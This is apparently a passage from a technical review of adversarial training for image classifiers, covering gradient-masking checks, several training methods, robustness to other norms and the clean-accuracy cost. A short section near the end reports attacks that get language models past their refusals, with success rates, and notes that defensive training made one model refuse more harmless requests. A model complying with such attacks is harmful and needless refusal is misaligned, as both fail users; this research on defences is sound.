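The choice of attack also changes the comparison with other methods. RAT leads TRADES on CIFAR-100 by 10.6 points under PGD but by only 2.2 under CW. On ImageNette, the lead falls from 8.1 points to 2.6. On CIFAR-10, it remains large, at 14.5 points under CW. However, Fu and colleagues' network also did well under CW despite having almost no real robustness.

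The NAttack results are weaker evidence of masking. On CIFAR-10, RAT's accuracy was 69.70% under NAttack and 70.57% under PGD, although PGD can use gradients and so should be the stronger attack. But the test used only 1,000 images, so a difference of 0.9 points could easily be chance. NAttack also beat PGD against standard adversarial training, by 0.5 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.7 on ImageNette, so this pattern is not specific to RAT.

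RAT still classified 69.70% of the images correctly under NAttack, which can make 12 times as many queries as Square Attack did against feature scattering. That makes a complete collapse on CIFAR-10 less likely, but does not rule it out.

### Three checks for masked gradients

Song and colleagues argue that RAT passes three standard checks for gradient masking and therefore does not mask gradients. Passing these checks is only weak evidence against masking, although failing any of them would be good evidence for it.

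1. **One-step attacks should be weaker than iterative ones.** RAT has 77.51% accuracy under FGSM and 70.57% under ten-step PGD, so it passes. Feature scattering passes with almost identical figures, 77.40% and 70.85%, and its accuracy over all attacks is 37.40%. The check can catch an iterative attack that fails badly, but not one that makes some progress and then gets stuck.
2. **Black-box attacks should be weaker than attacks that use gradients.** CW beats NAttack against RAT on all three datasets, but PGD does so only on CIFAR-100. Even a clear pass would show only that the gradient-based attack is the better of the two. Both could be far from the worst perturbation.
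3. **Accuracy should fall as ε grows.** RAT's accuracy under PGD falls as ε rises to 16/255. A masked network would normally pass too, since larger perturbations do some damage even in a poor direction. It would be more informative to raise ε to about 128/255, which is enough to turn any photograph plain grey. A network must give every grey image the same answer, so on CIFAR-10 a competent attack has to bring accuracy down to 10% or less.

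Lee, Lee and Yoon likewise concluded that AVmixup was not masking gradients, because perturbations made on other networks fooled it less often than PGD did. Naseer and colleagues point out that AVmixup and feature scattering generally pass such checks but may still mask gradients.

Song and colleagues also ran PGD for up to 100 steps, and RAT's accuracy levelled off about 10 points above the next-best method. Extra steps help an attack that is progressing slowly but do little for one that is stuck. Feature scattering lost only 2 points of accuracy between 20 and 100 steps.

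### The experiment that would settle it

The most useful test would be to run the full AutoAttack on a trained RAT network, then the guided attack, and then PGD perturbations made on an ordinary network. The last test needs hardly any computation, and it was enough to reveal the weakness of Fu and colleagues' network.

Computing time is not much of an obstacle to checking the gains. Naseer and colleagues needed about 11 hours to run AutoAttack on a Wide ResNet for CIFAR-10 with one graphics processor. Training RAT takes about 64 hours on the same type of processor at the speed Song and colleagues reported. But the 2021 paper gives no link to code, so anyone working from it would need to retrain the network and decide how RAT should handle images on which PGD fails to fool it.

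Bunk and colleagues' figure of 51.99% for PGD training with a WRN-34 is a reasonable baseline. If RAT stayed above 60% under all these attacks, it would be a major advance for a network of its size. At around 52%, it would be about as robust as ordinary PGD training and have much higher clean accuracy, which would still be useful. A result below 45% would put it in the same position as feature scattering.

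AutoAttack alone would not show whether training on a region helps. That requires four networks with the same weight decay and learning-rate schedule, each stopped at its best checkpoint on held-out images:

| Network | Training points per image | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| A | PGD's final point | One-hot |
| B | PGD's final point | 55% for the true class |
| C | Two points on AVmixup's line | 100% to 10%, by distance |
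| D | Two points from RAT's triangle | 100% to 10%, by distance |

Comparing A with B would measure the effect of soft labels alone, with the same average softness as in RAT. C would add points at varied distances, with labels that vary to match. C and D differ only in the directions of their samples, so if D did better under AutoAttack, the improvement would be due to the triangle. Running AutoAttack on some training images as well would show whether RAT narrows the robust generalisation gap.

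## Have later methods that train on many perturbations done better?

Later methods have made modest gains. The best-tested one, EvoUAD-AT, was 3.1 points more accurate than TRADES under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 when both used a small network, and sampling perturbations accounts for about half of that gain. Other recent methods have larger reported gains under PGD but no AutoAttack results.

### How EvoUAD-AT samples perturbations

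Dong, Qu and colleagues introduced UAD-AT in *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness via Uncertainty-Aware Distributional Adversarial Training* (2024) and revised it as EvoUAD-AT in November 2026. Both versions build on TRADES, which trains a network to classify clean images correctly and to give each attacked image the same class probabilities as its clean original. EvoUAD-AT attacks each image once with PGD, then varies the network's internal features instead of the pixels.

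A convolutional layer turns an image into many channels, each a small grid of numbers that records where some pattern appears. For each training image, the procedure is:

1. Run ten-step PGD. The final image is the anchor of the search, and the images along the path determine how widely to search.
2. Take one gradient step from the clean image that lowers the loss for the true class, staying inside the ε-ball. This gives the corrected clean reference.
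3. Compute the anchor's channels after the network's second block, with the mean and standard deviation of each channel.
4. Draw eight sets of altered means and standard deviations from a Gaussian distribution stored for this image. Shift and rescale the anchor's channels to match each set.
5. Run the rest of the network on these eight candidates and rank them by how far their class probabilities are from the reference's.
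6. Move the Gaussian distribution towards the top four candidates and store it for the next epoch.
7. Train on the top two.

The corrected reference matters when the network misclassifies the clean image, because TRADES would then train the network to give the attacked image the same wrong answer.

The training loss is

$$L\big(f_\theta(x),y\big)+\beta\sum_{k=1}^{2}w_k\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_k)+\lambda_1 S+\lambda_2\,\big\|\nabla_{x'}L-\nabla_{\check x}L\big\|_2$$

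KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities agree and grows as they differ more. It compares the probabilities q for the reference, whose features also receive a random shift, with the probabilities p_k for each candidate. The weights w_k are 65% for the most threatening candidate and 35% for the second. S penalises differences between the channel statistics of the anchor x′ and the reference x̌. The last term is gradient matching, which makes the loss respond to pixel changes in the same way at both images. On CIFAR-10, β is 4, λ₁ is 1 and λ₂ is 0.05.

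### A sampled feature need not match any image

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, but after the second block of a ResNet-18 it is represented by 32,768 (128 channels of 16 × 16). Images in the ε-ball can therefore produce only a small fraction of the possible features. An arbitrary change to the channel statistics will nearly always give features outside that fraction, so the network trains mostly on features that no permitted attack could produce.

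EvoUAD-AT therefore covers a region of features rather than images. A low loss on its samples doesn't guarantee a low loss across the ε-ball, and the samples may be harder to classify than the worst image in that ball. Dong, Qu and colleagues prove a bound on how often the network misclassifies sampled features, but not on how often it misclassifies attacked images.

They do offer some evidence that the samples are realistic. For the 2024 version, they generated 1,000 PGD examples from each CIFAR-10 image and tested whether the features followed a normal distribution, and 97.4% passed. This supports using a Gaussian distribution, but each feature value can look Gaussian on its own even if the features together occupy only a small part of the space. They also show two-dimensional plots in which sampled features overlap with those of real attacks, which is weak evidence about a space with thousands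 of dimensions.

Training on unreachable features could still work as a form of data augmentation. Whether it does is a question for AutoAttack.

### Results under AutoAttack

Dong, Qu and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks at ε = 8/255 and compared EvoUAD-AT with nine other methods, including these:

| Method | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, PGD | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack | SVHN, AutoAttack |
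|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 83.80% | 51.40% | 47.68% | 23.18% | 46.07% |
| TRADES | 82.45% | 52.21% | 48.88% | 23.14% | 52.62% |
| UIAT | 85.01% | 54.63% | 49.11% | 25.73% | 52.45% |
| APT | 83.47% | 54.24% | 50.06% | 26.02% | 50.26% |
| DHAT | 85.59% | 54.46% | 50.34% | 26.37% | 52.62% |
| EvoUAD-AT | 86.83% | 55.78% | 52.02% | 27.39% | 53.51% |

APT, an earlier method, also samples features. UIAT uses a corrected clean reference but only one attacked point per image. DHAT is the strongest baseline.

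Under AutoAttack, EvoUAD-AT is more accurate than the best baseline by 1.7 points on CIFAR-10, 1.0 on CIFAR-100 and 0.9 on SVHN. These gains are much smaller than those reported for RAT, but much more believable. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 3.8 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD, about the same drop as for PGD training, so there is no sign that PGD overstates its robustness more than usual.

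However, the table omits some strong single-point methods. Rebuffi and colleagues combined CutMix with weight averaging and reached 52.28% on a ResNet-18 without extra data, slightly more than EvoUAD-AT. ReBAT reached 51.22% on a PreActResNet-18, a nearly identical network. The training settings differ, so these comparisons are rough, but they show that a small network can reach about 52% without training on a region.

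The advantage also shrinks with more training images. With one million generated images from a good diffusion model, the 2024 version raised a WRN-28-10 from 63.35% to 64.03% and a WRN-70-16 from 65.54% to 66.17%. We should expect this if sampling partly makes up for a lack of variety in the training images.

Dong, Qu and colleagues also trained for 200 epochs to look for robust overfitting. PGD training overfitted badly, while EvoUAD-AT largely avoided overfitting. Temporal ensembling, AWP and ReBAT also largely avoid it with a single point per image, so this result isn't evidence that sampling in particular prevents it.

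### About half the gain comes from sampling

The two versions of the method make it possible to separate its parts on CIFAR-10:

| Training method | Clean | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 82.45% | 48.88% |
| With random feature statistics around the attacked image's | 82.34% | 47.86% |
| With the 2024 sampling | 85.29% | 50.35% |
| With the 2026 search | 85.35% | 50.49% |
| 2024 sampling and corrected reference | 86.37% | 50.52% |
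| 2024 sampling and gradient matching | 85.62% | 51.03% |
| Full 2024 method | 86.78% | 51.94% |
| Full 2026 method | 86.83% | 52.02% |

Sampling with the 2026 search adds 1.6 points to TRADES, and the extra loss terms add the other 1.5. Softer labels probably don't explain the gain over TRADES, because TRADES already trains attacked images on the network's own probabilities instead of one-hot labels.

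Training on more varied perturbations does not by itself improve robustness. Random statistics lowered AutoAttack accuracy by a point when centred on the attacked image's features, and by 5.6 points when centred on zero. The 2024 version did better by matching the spread of its samples to the variation among the images on PGD's path and attacks from earlier epochs.

The evolutionary search adds almost nothing to robustness. Picking the most threatening candidates is the main new idea of the 2026 version, but it improved on the 2024 version by only 0.14 points when used alone and by 0.08 points in the full method. Differences this small could easily come from chance variation between training runs.

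Dong, Qu and colleagues also compared the search with a more direct source of variety, which is to run PGD from several random starts:

| Source of variety | AutoAttack | Minutes per epoch |
|---|---|---|
| None (TRADES) | 48.88% | 2.58 |
| 3 PGD starts | 49.24% | 6.93 |
| 5 PGD starts | 49.79% | 11.30 |
| 10 PGD starts | 50.43% | 21.99 |
| 15 PGD starts | 50.57% | 32.78 |
| Feature search | 50.41% | 3.20 |

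(The feature search scores 50.49% elsewhere in the paper.)

Fifteen starts add 1.7 points but make training nearly 13 times slower, and ten starts give most of that gain. Unlike sampled features, these perturbations all come from the ε-ball. But the paper describes them as samples for estimating the spread of features, so this is not a clean test of training on several attacked images. The feature search is more practical because it gives about the same robustness and takes only 24% more time than TRADES.

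### Batch-in-Batch: several starts, then selection

*Batch-in-Batch* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2024) still perturbs pixels. It makes m copies of each batch of images, gives each copy a different starting perturbation, attacks all the copies in parallel and selects which of the resulting images to train on.

To spread out the starting points, they divide the range of allowed shifts for each pixel value into m equal intervals and randomly assign a different one to each copy. With m = 4 and ε equal to 8 brightness levels, one copy's shift for a given pixel value lies between −8 and −4, another's between −4 and 0, and so on. For CIFAR-10, this raises the typical L2 distance between two starting points from 1.42 to about 1.63. The increase is small because random points in so many dimensions are already far apart.

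There are three selection rules. The checkpoint rule keeps one result per image, choosing the misclassified one closest to the clean image if there is one. The greedy rule keeps every misclassified result and drops the rest, so an image may contribute several training points or none. The balanced rule works like the greedy one but also considers the clean images. The table shows accuracy under 50-step PGD at ε = 8/255, for networks trained with ten-step PGD:

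| Dataset and network | Plain PGD | Checkpoint | Greedy | Balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PreActResNet-18 | 48.44% | 48.85% | 51.76% | 49.71% |
| CIFAR-10, WRN-28-10 | 46.33% | 46.39% | 49.61% | 48.34% |
| SVHN, WRN-28-10 | 51.64% | 50.78% | 59.38% | 60.08% |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-28-10 | 25.23% | 25.76% | 23.44% | 22.27% |

Most of the gain comes from dropping correctly classified results. The checkpoint rule also uses several starts, but it barely improves on plain PGD training. Wu, Peng and colleagues tested the spread-out starts separately on CIFAR-10 at ε = 16/255, using the greedy rule. Replacing ordinary random starts with spread-out ones added 0.8 points for PGD training and 0.2 for training with N-FGSM, a one-step attack that begins from strong random noise.

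The greedy rule probably acts much like a softer label, because training stops pushing the network to be more confident once it classifies an attacked image correctly. The networks did become less confident, which Wu, Peng and colleagues compare to label smoothing. On CIFAR-100, which has only 500 training images per class, the same rule lowered robust accuracy, and they suggest that it discarded useful examples.

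The size of the gains is uncertain. The paper has no AutoAttack results and reports the checkpoint with the highest robust accuracy on the test set. On CIFAR-10, its PGD baseline is less robust with the WRN-28-10 than with the much smaller PreActResNet-18. Larger networks normally do better, so the WRN-28-10 baseline was probably poorly trained.

Fifty-step PGD can also greatly overestimate the robustness of networks trained with one-step attacks. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports a WRN-28-10 trained this way whose accuracy was 51.31% under 50-step PGD but 42.43% under AutoAttack. This 8.9-point difference is much larger than the 2.3 points that the greedy rule added to N-FGSM training on CIFAR-10 with the same architecture. The rule added 13.3 points on SVHN, which would be impressive if the gain held under AutoAttack.

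### Masking and mixing: variety with soft labels

Adachi and colleagues create varied perturbations from a single PGD run. They draw a random rectangle on the image and apply the perturbation at one strength inside it and another outside, such as 70% and 30%. The two strengths add up to 100%. All the samples stay in the ε-ball, and the method softens their labels by varying amounts.

On CIFAR-10, the method reached 80.66% under 20-step PGD, about 30 points above PGD training. The ablation shows that the method depends on its labels:

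| Training method | Accuracy under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|
| PGD, one-hot labels | 50.80% |
| PGD, soft labels | 54.78% |
| Masking and mixing, one-hot labels | 49.25% |
| Masking and mixing, soft labels | 80.66% |

Training on varied perturbations with one-hot labels did slightly worse than ordinary PGD training. Adding soft labels led to much higher accuracy under one attack, but accuracy under CW was only 56.90%, 24 points lower. This gap between two attacks in the same ε-ball is far larger than RAT's and strongly suggests gradient masking. On CIFAR-100, the combined method was slightly less accurate than AVmixup under CW (18.48% against 19.80%).

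Even the CW figures are hard to trust. Adachi and colleagues report 30.16% accuracy under CW for PGD training on CIFAR-10, whereas other papers report between 47% and 50%. Adachi and colleagues also did not run AutoAttack.

### Sampling without an attack

Some methods train on random perturbations instead of searching for ones that raise the loss. They are designed to improve probabilistic robustness, the chance that a network classifies an image correctly after a random perturbation. The simplest minimise the average loss over the sampled perturbations. Others minimise the average of only the highest few per cent of the losses, to get closer to the worst case.

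Uniform random samples from the ε-ball do not get very close to the worst case. For a linear classifier with 3,072 weights of equal size, such noise typically shifts the margin by only 1/96 as much as an attacker can, and even the worst 5% of samples average about 2% of the attacker's shift.

In *PRBench*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared 13 training methods using 229 networks on seven datasets. Training on the worst point usually gave better results than training on random samples, even for probabilistic robustness. Training on random samples gave higher clean accuracy and a smaller gap between training and test performance, but lower adversarial robustness.

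One method in the benchmark, AT-PR (2025), combines the two approaches. It runs PGD from several starts and explores the decision boundary to find the adversarial example surrounded by the largest region of other adversarial examples, then trains on that example alone. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that it has the strengths of both approaches but takes longer to train. Because AT-PR trains only on the example it selects, this result does not show that training on many perturbations helps.

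*Distributional Adversarial Loss* (2024) lets the attacker choose from a set of distributions around each image, and uses the average loss over the worst one. This reduces to the usual worst-case loss if every distribution is a single point, and to a plain average if there is only one distribution. The paper proves a generalisation guarantee that depends on the complexity of the classifier and the number of distributions, but this doesn't show that training on a region would work better than training on a single point for real images.

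### Nobody has compared them at equal compute

None of these studies compares training on a region with training on a single point using the same amount of computation. This matters fairly little for EvoUAD-AT, which takes 3.97 minutes per epoch against 3.28 for TRADES. An extra 21% of computing time would be unlikely to raise TRADES by three points. The missing comparison matters much more for methods that run several attacks per image.

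Some indirect evidence suggests that training on several perturbations may help more than searching harder for the single worst one. BETA's more thorough search for a worst point did not raise peak robust accuracy, whereas ten PGD starts added 1.6 points to TRADES in Dong, Qu and colleagues' experiment. However, the two experiments used different baselines and attacks.

A larger network is probably a better use of computing time than ten PGD starts. With one attacked point per image, Rebuffi and colleagues' recipe gained 5.2 points when they replaced a ResNet-18 with a WRN-28-10, which needs roughly ten times as much computation per image. That is more than three times the gain from the ten starts.

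A simple, direct test would be to train two networks with the same number of PGD starts per image, one on all the resulting perturbations and the other on only the most damaging one. Nearly all the computation goes into the attacks, so both networks would need almost the same amount, and any difference in accuracy under AutoAttack would come from training on several points.

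## Does the robustness carry over to perturbations of other kinds?

The robustness carries over only partly. A network that resists L∞ attacks often has little resistance to L1 attacks, which can change a few pixel values by a large amount. Song and colleagues tested RAT on larger L∞ perturbations and on images degraded by blur, weather and compression, but not on attacks in other norms. RAT did well on the degraded images, mostly because it also classifies clean images better.

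### Why one ball says little about another

The L∞ ball of radius 8/255 contains every change with an L2 norm below about 0.03, but only some of the larger ones, because its corners are √d times as far from its centre as its faces are. For a CIFAR-10 image, √d is about 55. L2 attacks on CIFAR-10 usually have a limit of 0.5, about 16 times the radius of the L∞ ball. The L∞ ball does not contain the L2 ball of radius 0.5, even though its volume is more than 10^690 times as large.

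A linear classifier shows why this matters. An L∞ attack lowers its margin by ε‖w‖₁, as in the three-input example. An L2 attack lowers it by ε times the L2 length of the weights, and an L1 attack, which limits the sum of the absolute changes, lowers it by ε times the largest absolute weight. These are cases of a general rule that Yan and colleagues use, which also holds approximately for networks when the changes are small.

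Consider two invented classifiers whose weights have the same L2 length, with the usual CIFAR-10 limits of 8/255 for L∞, 0.5 for L2 and 12 for L1:

| Weights | Margin lost to L∞ attack | To L2 attack | To L1 attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: 3,072 weights of size 1 | 96 | 28 | 12 |
| B: 48 weights of size 8, the rest zero | 12 | 28 | 96 |

Training against L∞ attacks penalises the sum of the absolute weights, so it favours classifiers like B. An L1 attack does eight times as much damage to B as to A.

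### Accuracy under other norms

Real networks show the same pattern. Yan and colleagues trained a PreActResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 against different norms and tested it against all three, with the limits above. The table gives the results for SGD at the best checkpoint. Union accuracy is the share of images that the network classifies correctly under every attack.

| Trained against | Clean | L∞ | L2 | L1 | Union |
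|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L∞ | 78.6% | 45.8% | 58.2% | 8.1% | 8.1% |
| L2 | 87.6% | 25.9% | 65.5% | 25.0% | 20.5% |
| L1 | 84.1% | 17.1% | 59.2% | 53.1% | 17.1% |
| L∞ and L1 | 79.2% | 40.8% | 64.9% | 52.2% | 40.4% |

On RAT's architecture, WRN-34-10, L∞ training gave only 8.0% accuracy under L1 attacks. But a vision transformer (ViT-B) trained only against L∞ attacks had 32.6% accuracy under L1, slightly more than under L∞.

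*Auto-ART* (2026) reports a similar weakness in ten networks from RobustBench. On average, a network's accuracy was 23.5 points lower under its worst norm than under L∞, and the L∞-trained networks were consistently weakest against L1 attacks.

There is little reason to expect RAT to do better here. Its samples come from the path of an L∞ attack, so they spread small changes over most of the image. Rescaling such a perturbation does not turn it into a large change to a few values. ADT's designers explicitly limited their claims to one threat model, and the same caution should apply to RAT.

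### Larger L∞ budgets

Song and colleagues tested RAT against ten-step PGD at perturbation budgets from 0 to 16/255. RAT outperformed the other methods at every budget, and its lead grew as the budget increased. They found the same on CIFAR-100 and ImageNette.

RAT trains on perturbations closer to these budgets than most competing methods do. On CIFAR-10, RAT and AVmixup train on some perturbations of up to 16/255, twice the limit in standard adversarial training. The test therefore partly compares networks trained on larger perturbations with networks that were not.

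The attack is also weaker at large budgets. Ten steps of 2/255 can move a pixel value by at most 20 levels, but at a budget of 16/255 the allowed range is 32 levels wide. With a uniformly random start, about three-eighths of the values could not reach the end the gradient points towards, even if the gradient's sign never changed. PGD already overestimates RAT's robustness at 8/255, so the PGD results at 16/255 need the same check with stronger attacks.

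### Blur, weather and compression

Ordinary image damage is usually much larger than an adversarial perturbation. Brightening an image by a tenth of the full range changes every value by about 25 levels, three times the usual L∞ limit, and gives an L2 distance of 5.5. But most classifiers are far more accurate on damaged images than on attacked ones, because the damage isn't chosen to fool a particular network.

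CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C are test sets of artificially damaged images. Song and colleagues left out random noise and used 12 types of damage, covering blur, weather and digital effects such as compression, each at five levels of severity.

| Dataset | Training method | Clean | Damaged (average) | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 95.42% | 81.15% | 14.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | Standard adversarial | 86.92% | 81.58% | 5.3 |
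| CIFAR-10 | ADT | 87.98% | 77.36% | 10.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | AVmixup | 92.40% | 87.05% | 5.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | RAT | 93.17% | 87.94% | 5.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | Ordinary | 78.75% | 57.45% | 21.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | Standard adversarial | 60.03% | 52.87% | 7.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | ADT | 62.63% | 50.79% | 11.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | AVmixup | 69.48% | 61.48% | 8.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | RAT | 70.65% | 62.44% | 8.2 |

These are probably RAT's most reliable results, because masked gradients cannot inflate them. RAT has the highest average on both datasets.

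Its lead over standard adversarial training is almost entirely a lead in clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10 RAT is 6.25 points better on clean images and 6.36 points better on damaged ones. On CIFAR-100 the leads are 10.62 and 9.57 points. RAT's small lead over AVmixup also hardly changes between clean and damaged images. (If RAT's true clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 is 90.94%, the lower of the two figures in the 2021 paper, about 2.3 points of its lead on damaged images would remain unexplained.)

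Ordinary training has the highest clean accuracy but loses 14 points on damaged images, so high clean accuracy alone is not enough. Adversarial training reduces this loss to about 5 points, and RAT keeps that benefit while recovering much of the clean accuracy. Training on a region doesn't guarantee this, since ADT was 4.2 points worse than standard adversarial training on damaged CIFAR-10 images, although slightly better on clean ones. Much of ADT's shortfall came from images with altered contrast, where it scored 45.7% and standard adversarial training scored 76.4%.

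Accuracy also varies widely between types of damage, which the averages don't show. On CIFAR-10 images blurred as if seen through frosted glass, RAT scored 83.3% and the ordinary network 53.3%. On foggy images, the ordinary network scored 90.6%, RAT 83.0% and standard adversarial training 71.7%. Someone who expects mostly fog or low contrast would do better with ordinary training.

Good results on damaged images are also weak evidence of robustness to attacks. In *RAMP*, Jiang and Singh (2024) tested a network built to withstand image damage. It classified 91.1% of damaged CIFAR-10 images correctly, but its union accuracy was 0% against six attacks that use effects such as fog, snow and elastic warping.

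### What 1,440 training set-ups show

*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) examines which choices help networks resist perturbations they were not trained on. The study fine-tuned 40 pre-trained networks, with 5 to 90 million parameters, on six small datasets. It used two losses (plain adversarial training and TRADES) and three amounts of fine-tuning, for a total of 1,440 combinations. Training used only L∞ attacks of up to 4/255.

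Each network was then tested on clean images, damaged images, and AutoAttack under the L∞, L2 and L1 norms, for a total of 7,200 measurements. Only three of these five conditions test other kinds of perturbation, although the paper describes all five as unseen. Clean images are not perturbed, and the L∞ limit was the same as in training.

The best network was ConvNeXt-Base, a convolutional network with ordinary supervised pre-training on a large image collection. Its accuracy averaged 66% over all datasets and conditions with TRADES, and 53% with plain adversarial training. A vision transformer of similar size, also with supervised pre-training on a large collection, averaged 31% with TRADES. Some of that difference may come from tuning, since each combination had a limited computing budget for choosing its settings. Pre-training against attacks helped most when fine-tuning lasted only five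 epochs or changed only the final layer.

Networks that ranked well in one condition usually ranked well in the others. The average rank correlation between conditions was about 0.80, and was higher for large networks (0.85) than for small ones (0.61). But some networks barely learned the task, with an average accuracy as low as 9%, and these rank near the bottom on any test, so the correlation does not mean that L∞ training protects against every kind of perturbation.

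Clean accuracy was most closely related to accuracy on damaged images and least closely related to accuracy under L1 attacks. RAT's results on damaged images fit this pattern, but the weaker relationship with L1 accuracy is a reason not to expect similar gains under L1 attacks.

### Training against several norms at once

The direct remedy is to include the other norms in training. Jiang and Singh compare several ways of doing this on CIFAR-10 with a PreActResNet-18, and test them with AutoAttack at the usual limits:

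| Training perturbation | Clean | L∞ | L2 | L1 | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three norms, losses averaged (AVG) | 84.6% | 40.8% | 68.4% | 52.1% | 40.1% |
| L∞ or L1, chosen at random (E-AT) | 82.2% | 42.7% | 67.5% | 53.6% | 42.4% |
| The worst of the three (MAX) | 80.4% | 45.7% | 66.0% | 48.6% | 44.0% |
| RAMP | 81.2% | 46.0% | 65.8% | 48.3% | 44.6% |

Averaging over the three norms gave union accuracy about 4 points lower than training on the worst of them. Plain averaging within a single ball has the same weakness. Averaging over the norms did keep clean accuracy higher.

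RAMP trains on the worse of an L∞ and an L1 attack. It also pulls the predictions under the L1 attack towards those under the L∞ attack, for images that the network classifies correctly under the L∞ attack. To the adversarial update it adds the update from ordinary training on clean images, but only in layers where the two point in similar directions. RAMP's lead of 0.6 points over MAX is no larger than the variation between runs.

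RAMP and E-AT can leave L2 attacks out of training because training on L∞ and L1 attacks protects against them nearly as well. For a linear classifier, ‖w‖₂² is at most ‖w‖₁ times the largest weight. With the usual limits, an L2 attack therefore does at most 0.5/√(12 × 8/255), or 81%, of the damage done by the stronger of the L∞ and L1 attacks. In Yan and colleagues' experiments, training on L∞ and L1 gave 64.9% accuracy under L2 attacks, close to the 65.5% from training on L2 itself. But this depends on the limits. When Jiang and Singh raised the L2 limit from 0.5 to 1.5, E-AT's union accuracy was only 25.5%, against 37.1% for RAMP, which then included L2 attacks in training.

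Training on several norms also helps somewhat against attacks that none of those norms cover. Under the six attacks with effects such as fog and snow, a WRN-28-10 trained only against L∞ had a union accuracy of 19.1%. MAX raised this to 24.4% and RAMP to 26.1%. On ordinary image damage, though, MAX scored lower than the L∞-trained network (71.0% versus 73.4%).

Adding more kinds of attack to training eventually creates conflicts. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) measures how training an L∞-robust CIFAR-10 network on one of 21 attacks affects its robustness to the others. Training on norm-limited attacks improved robustness to most "semantic" attacks, which alter properties such as colour, but training on most semantic attacks reduced robustness to norm-limited ones. The sum of the effects over all pairs was slightly negative.

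One way to reduce such conflicts is to use different network weights for different perturbations. In *Robust CurveMoE*, Zhang and Wang (2026) train one network against L1 attacks and another against L∞ attacks, then find a curve of fairly robust networks between them. They take a few layers from four points on this curve, and a router picks one version of each layer for every image. Union accuracy under AutoAttack was higher than with the strongest earlier method they tested, by 2.4 points on CIFAR-100 and 2.1 points on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. Because an attacker might push images towards the wrong version of a layer, Zhang and Wang use only points on the curve that are reasonably robust to attacks in all three norms.

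None of these comparisons includes RAT. Testing it under L1 and L2 attacks would need no new training method, only a trained RAT network.

### Language models

Language models provide a similar test of whether training on varied perturbations protects against unseen attacks. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* compares methods that teach a model to refuse harmful requests while an attack perturbs its embeddings, the internal vectors that represent the input. On Llama3-8B, training on perturbed embeddings alone reduced the success rates of four attacks from between 30% and 99% to between 0% and 13%, but a fifth attack still succeeded 88% of the time. The paper's own method also trains on varied prompts from a second model. This lowered the fifth attack's success rate to 32%, and the share of harmful requests on which at least one attack succeeded from 88% to 36%.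 However, the fifth attack generates prompts in the same way as the training method, so it was no longer an unseen kind of attack. Adding varied prompts made little difference to the other four. Training on varied prompts without perturbed embeddings left one attack succeeding 88% of the time, so variety did not replace a search for the worst case. With or without varied prompts, training on perturbed embeddings also made the model less willing to answer harmless requests, lowering its score on a test of this from 0.66 to 0.46.

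## What does robustness cost in accuracy on clean images?

Adversarially trained classifiers usually get more clean images wrong than ordinary classifiers do. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, measured this loss for 186 robust networks from the RobustBench ranking. The fairest comparison is with an ordinary network of exactly the same architecture, which was possible for 90 of them:

| Benchmark | Networks compared | Average loss of clean accuracy |
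|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ limit of 8/255 | 41 | 7.9 points |
| CIFAR-10, L2 limit of 0.5 | 9 | 4.0 points |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ limit of 8/255 | 10 | 14.0 points |
| ImageNet, L∞ limit of 4/255 | 30 | 8.5 points |

For most of the other networks, Bunzel substituted a related architecture, which raises the CIFAR-100 figure to 17.5 points. That is probably too high, because the paper puts one CIFAR-100 network, with 75.13% clean accuracy, 20.21 points below its ordinary counterpart. The counterpart would then have 95.34% accuracy, which is its result on CIFAR-10 rather than CIFAR-100.

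### A model in which the loss is unavoidable

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proved that for some kinds of data no classifier can be both highly accurate and robust. Its model has two classes, y = +1 and y = −1. One robust feature equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise. There are also d weak features, each drawn from a Gaussian with mean ηy and standard deviation 1, where η is small. The model resembles Lee, Lee and Yoon's model of feature overfitting, but here the trade-off between accuracy and robustness remains even with unlimited data.

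With d = 10,000 weak features and η = 0.03, a single weak feature predicts the class only 51% of the time. The average of all 10,000 has mean 0.03y and standard deviation 0.01, so its sign is right 99.9% of the time. An attacker with ε = 2η = 0.06 can shift the mean of every weak feature from 0.03y to −0.03y, and the sign of the average is then right only 0.1% of the time. The same attack can only reduce the robust feature from 1 to 0.94, which leaves its sign unchanged.

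A classifier that uses only the robust feature is 95% accurate, with or without an attack. To do better on clean data, it must follow the weak features in the 5% of cases where the robust feature is wrong. But the attacker can make the other 95% look exactly like those cases, with the robust feature pointing to one class and the weak features to the other. The classifier cannot tell the two situations apart, and they need opposite answers. Each point of clean error therefore allows at most 95/5 = 19 points of robust accuracy:

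$$\text{robust accuracy}\ \le\ \frac{p}{1-p}\times\text{clean error},\qquad p=0.95$$

At 99% clean accuracy, robust accuracy is at most 19%. At 96% it is at most 76%.

Experiments on real images partly fit this model. When Tsipras and colleagues trained on full datasets, clean accuracy fell as the training ε grew. With very few training images, adversarial training instead raised clean accuracy, probably by acting as data augmentation. The gain was clearest on MNIST.

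### Are real classes far enough apart?

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argue that real images are different because their classes are well separated. They measured the L∞ distance between each image and the nearest training image of another class. The table converts the smallest distances to brightness levels of 1/255:

| Dataset | Smallest distance, training images | Smallest distance, test images | Usual attack limit |
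|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 188 | 207 | 25.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 54 | 56 | 8 |
| SVHN | 24 | 28 | 8 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 46 | 57 | 1.3 |

(These figures leave out a handful of duplicate or very noisy images in the last two datasets.)

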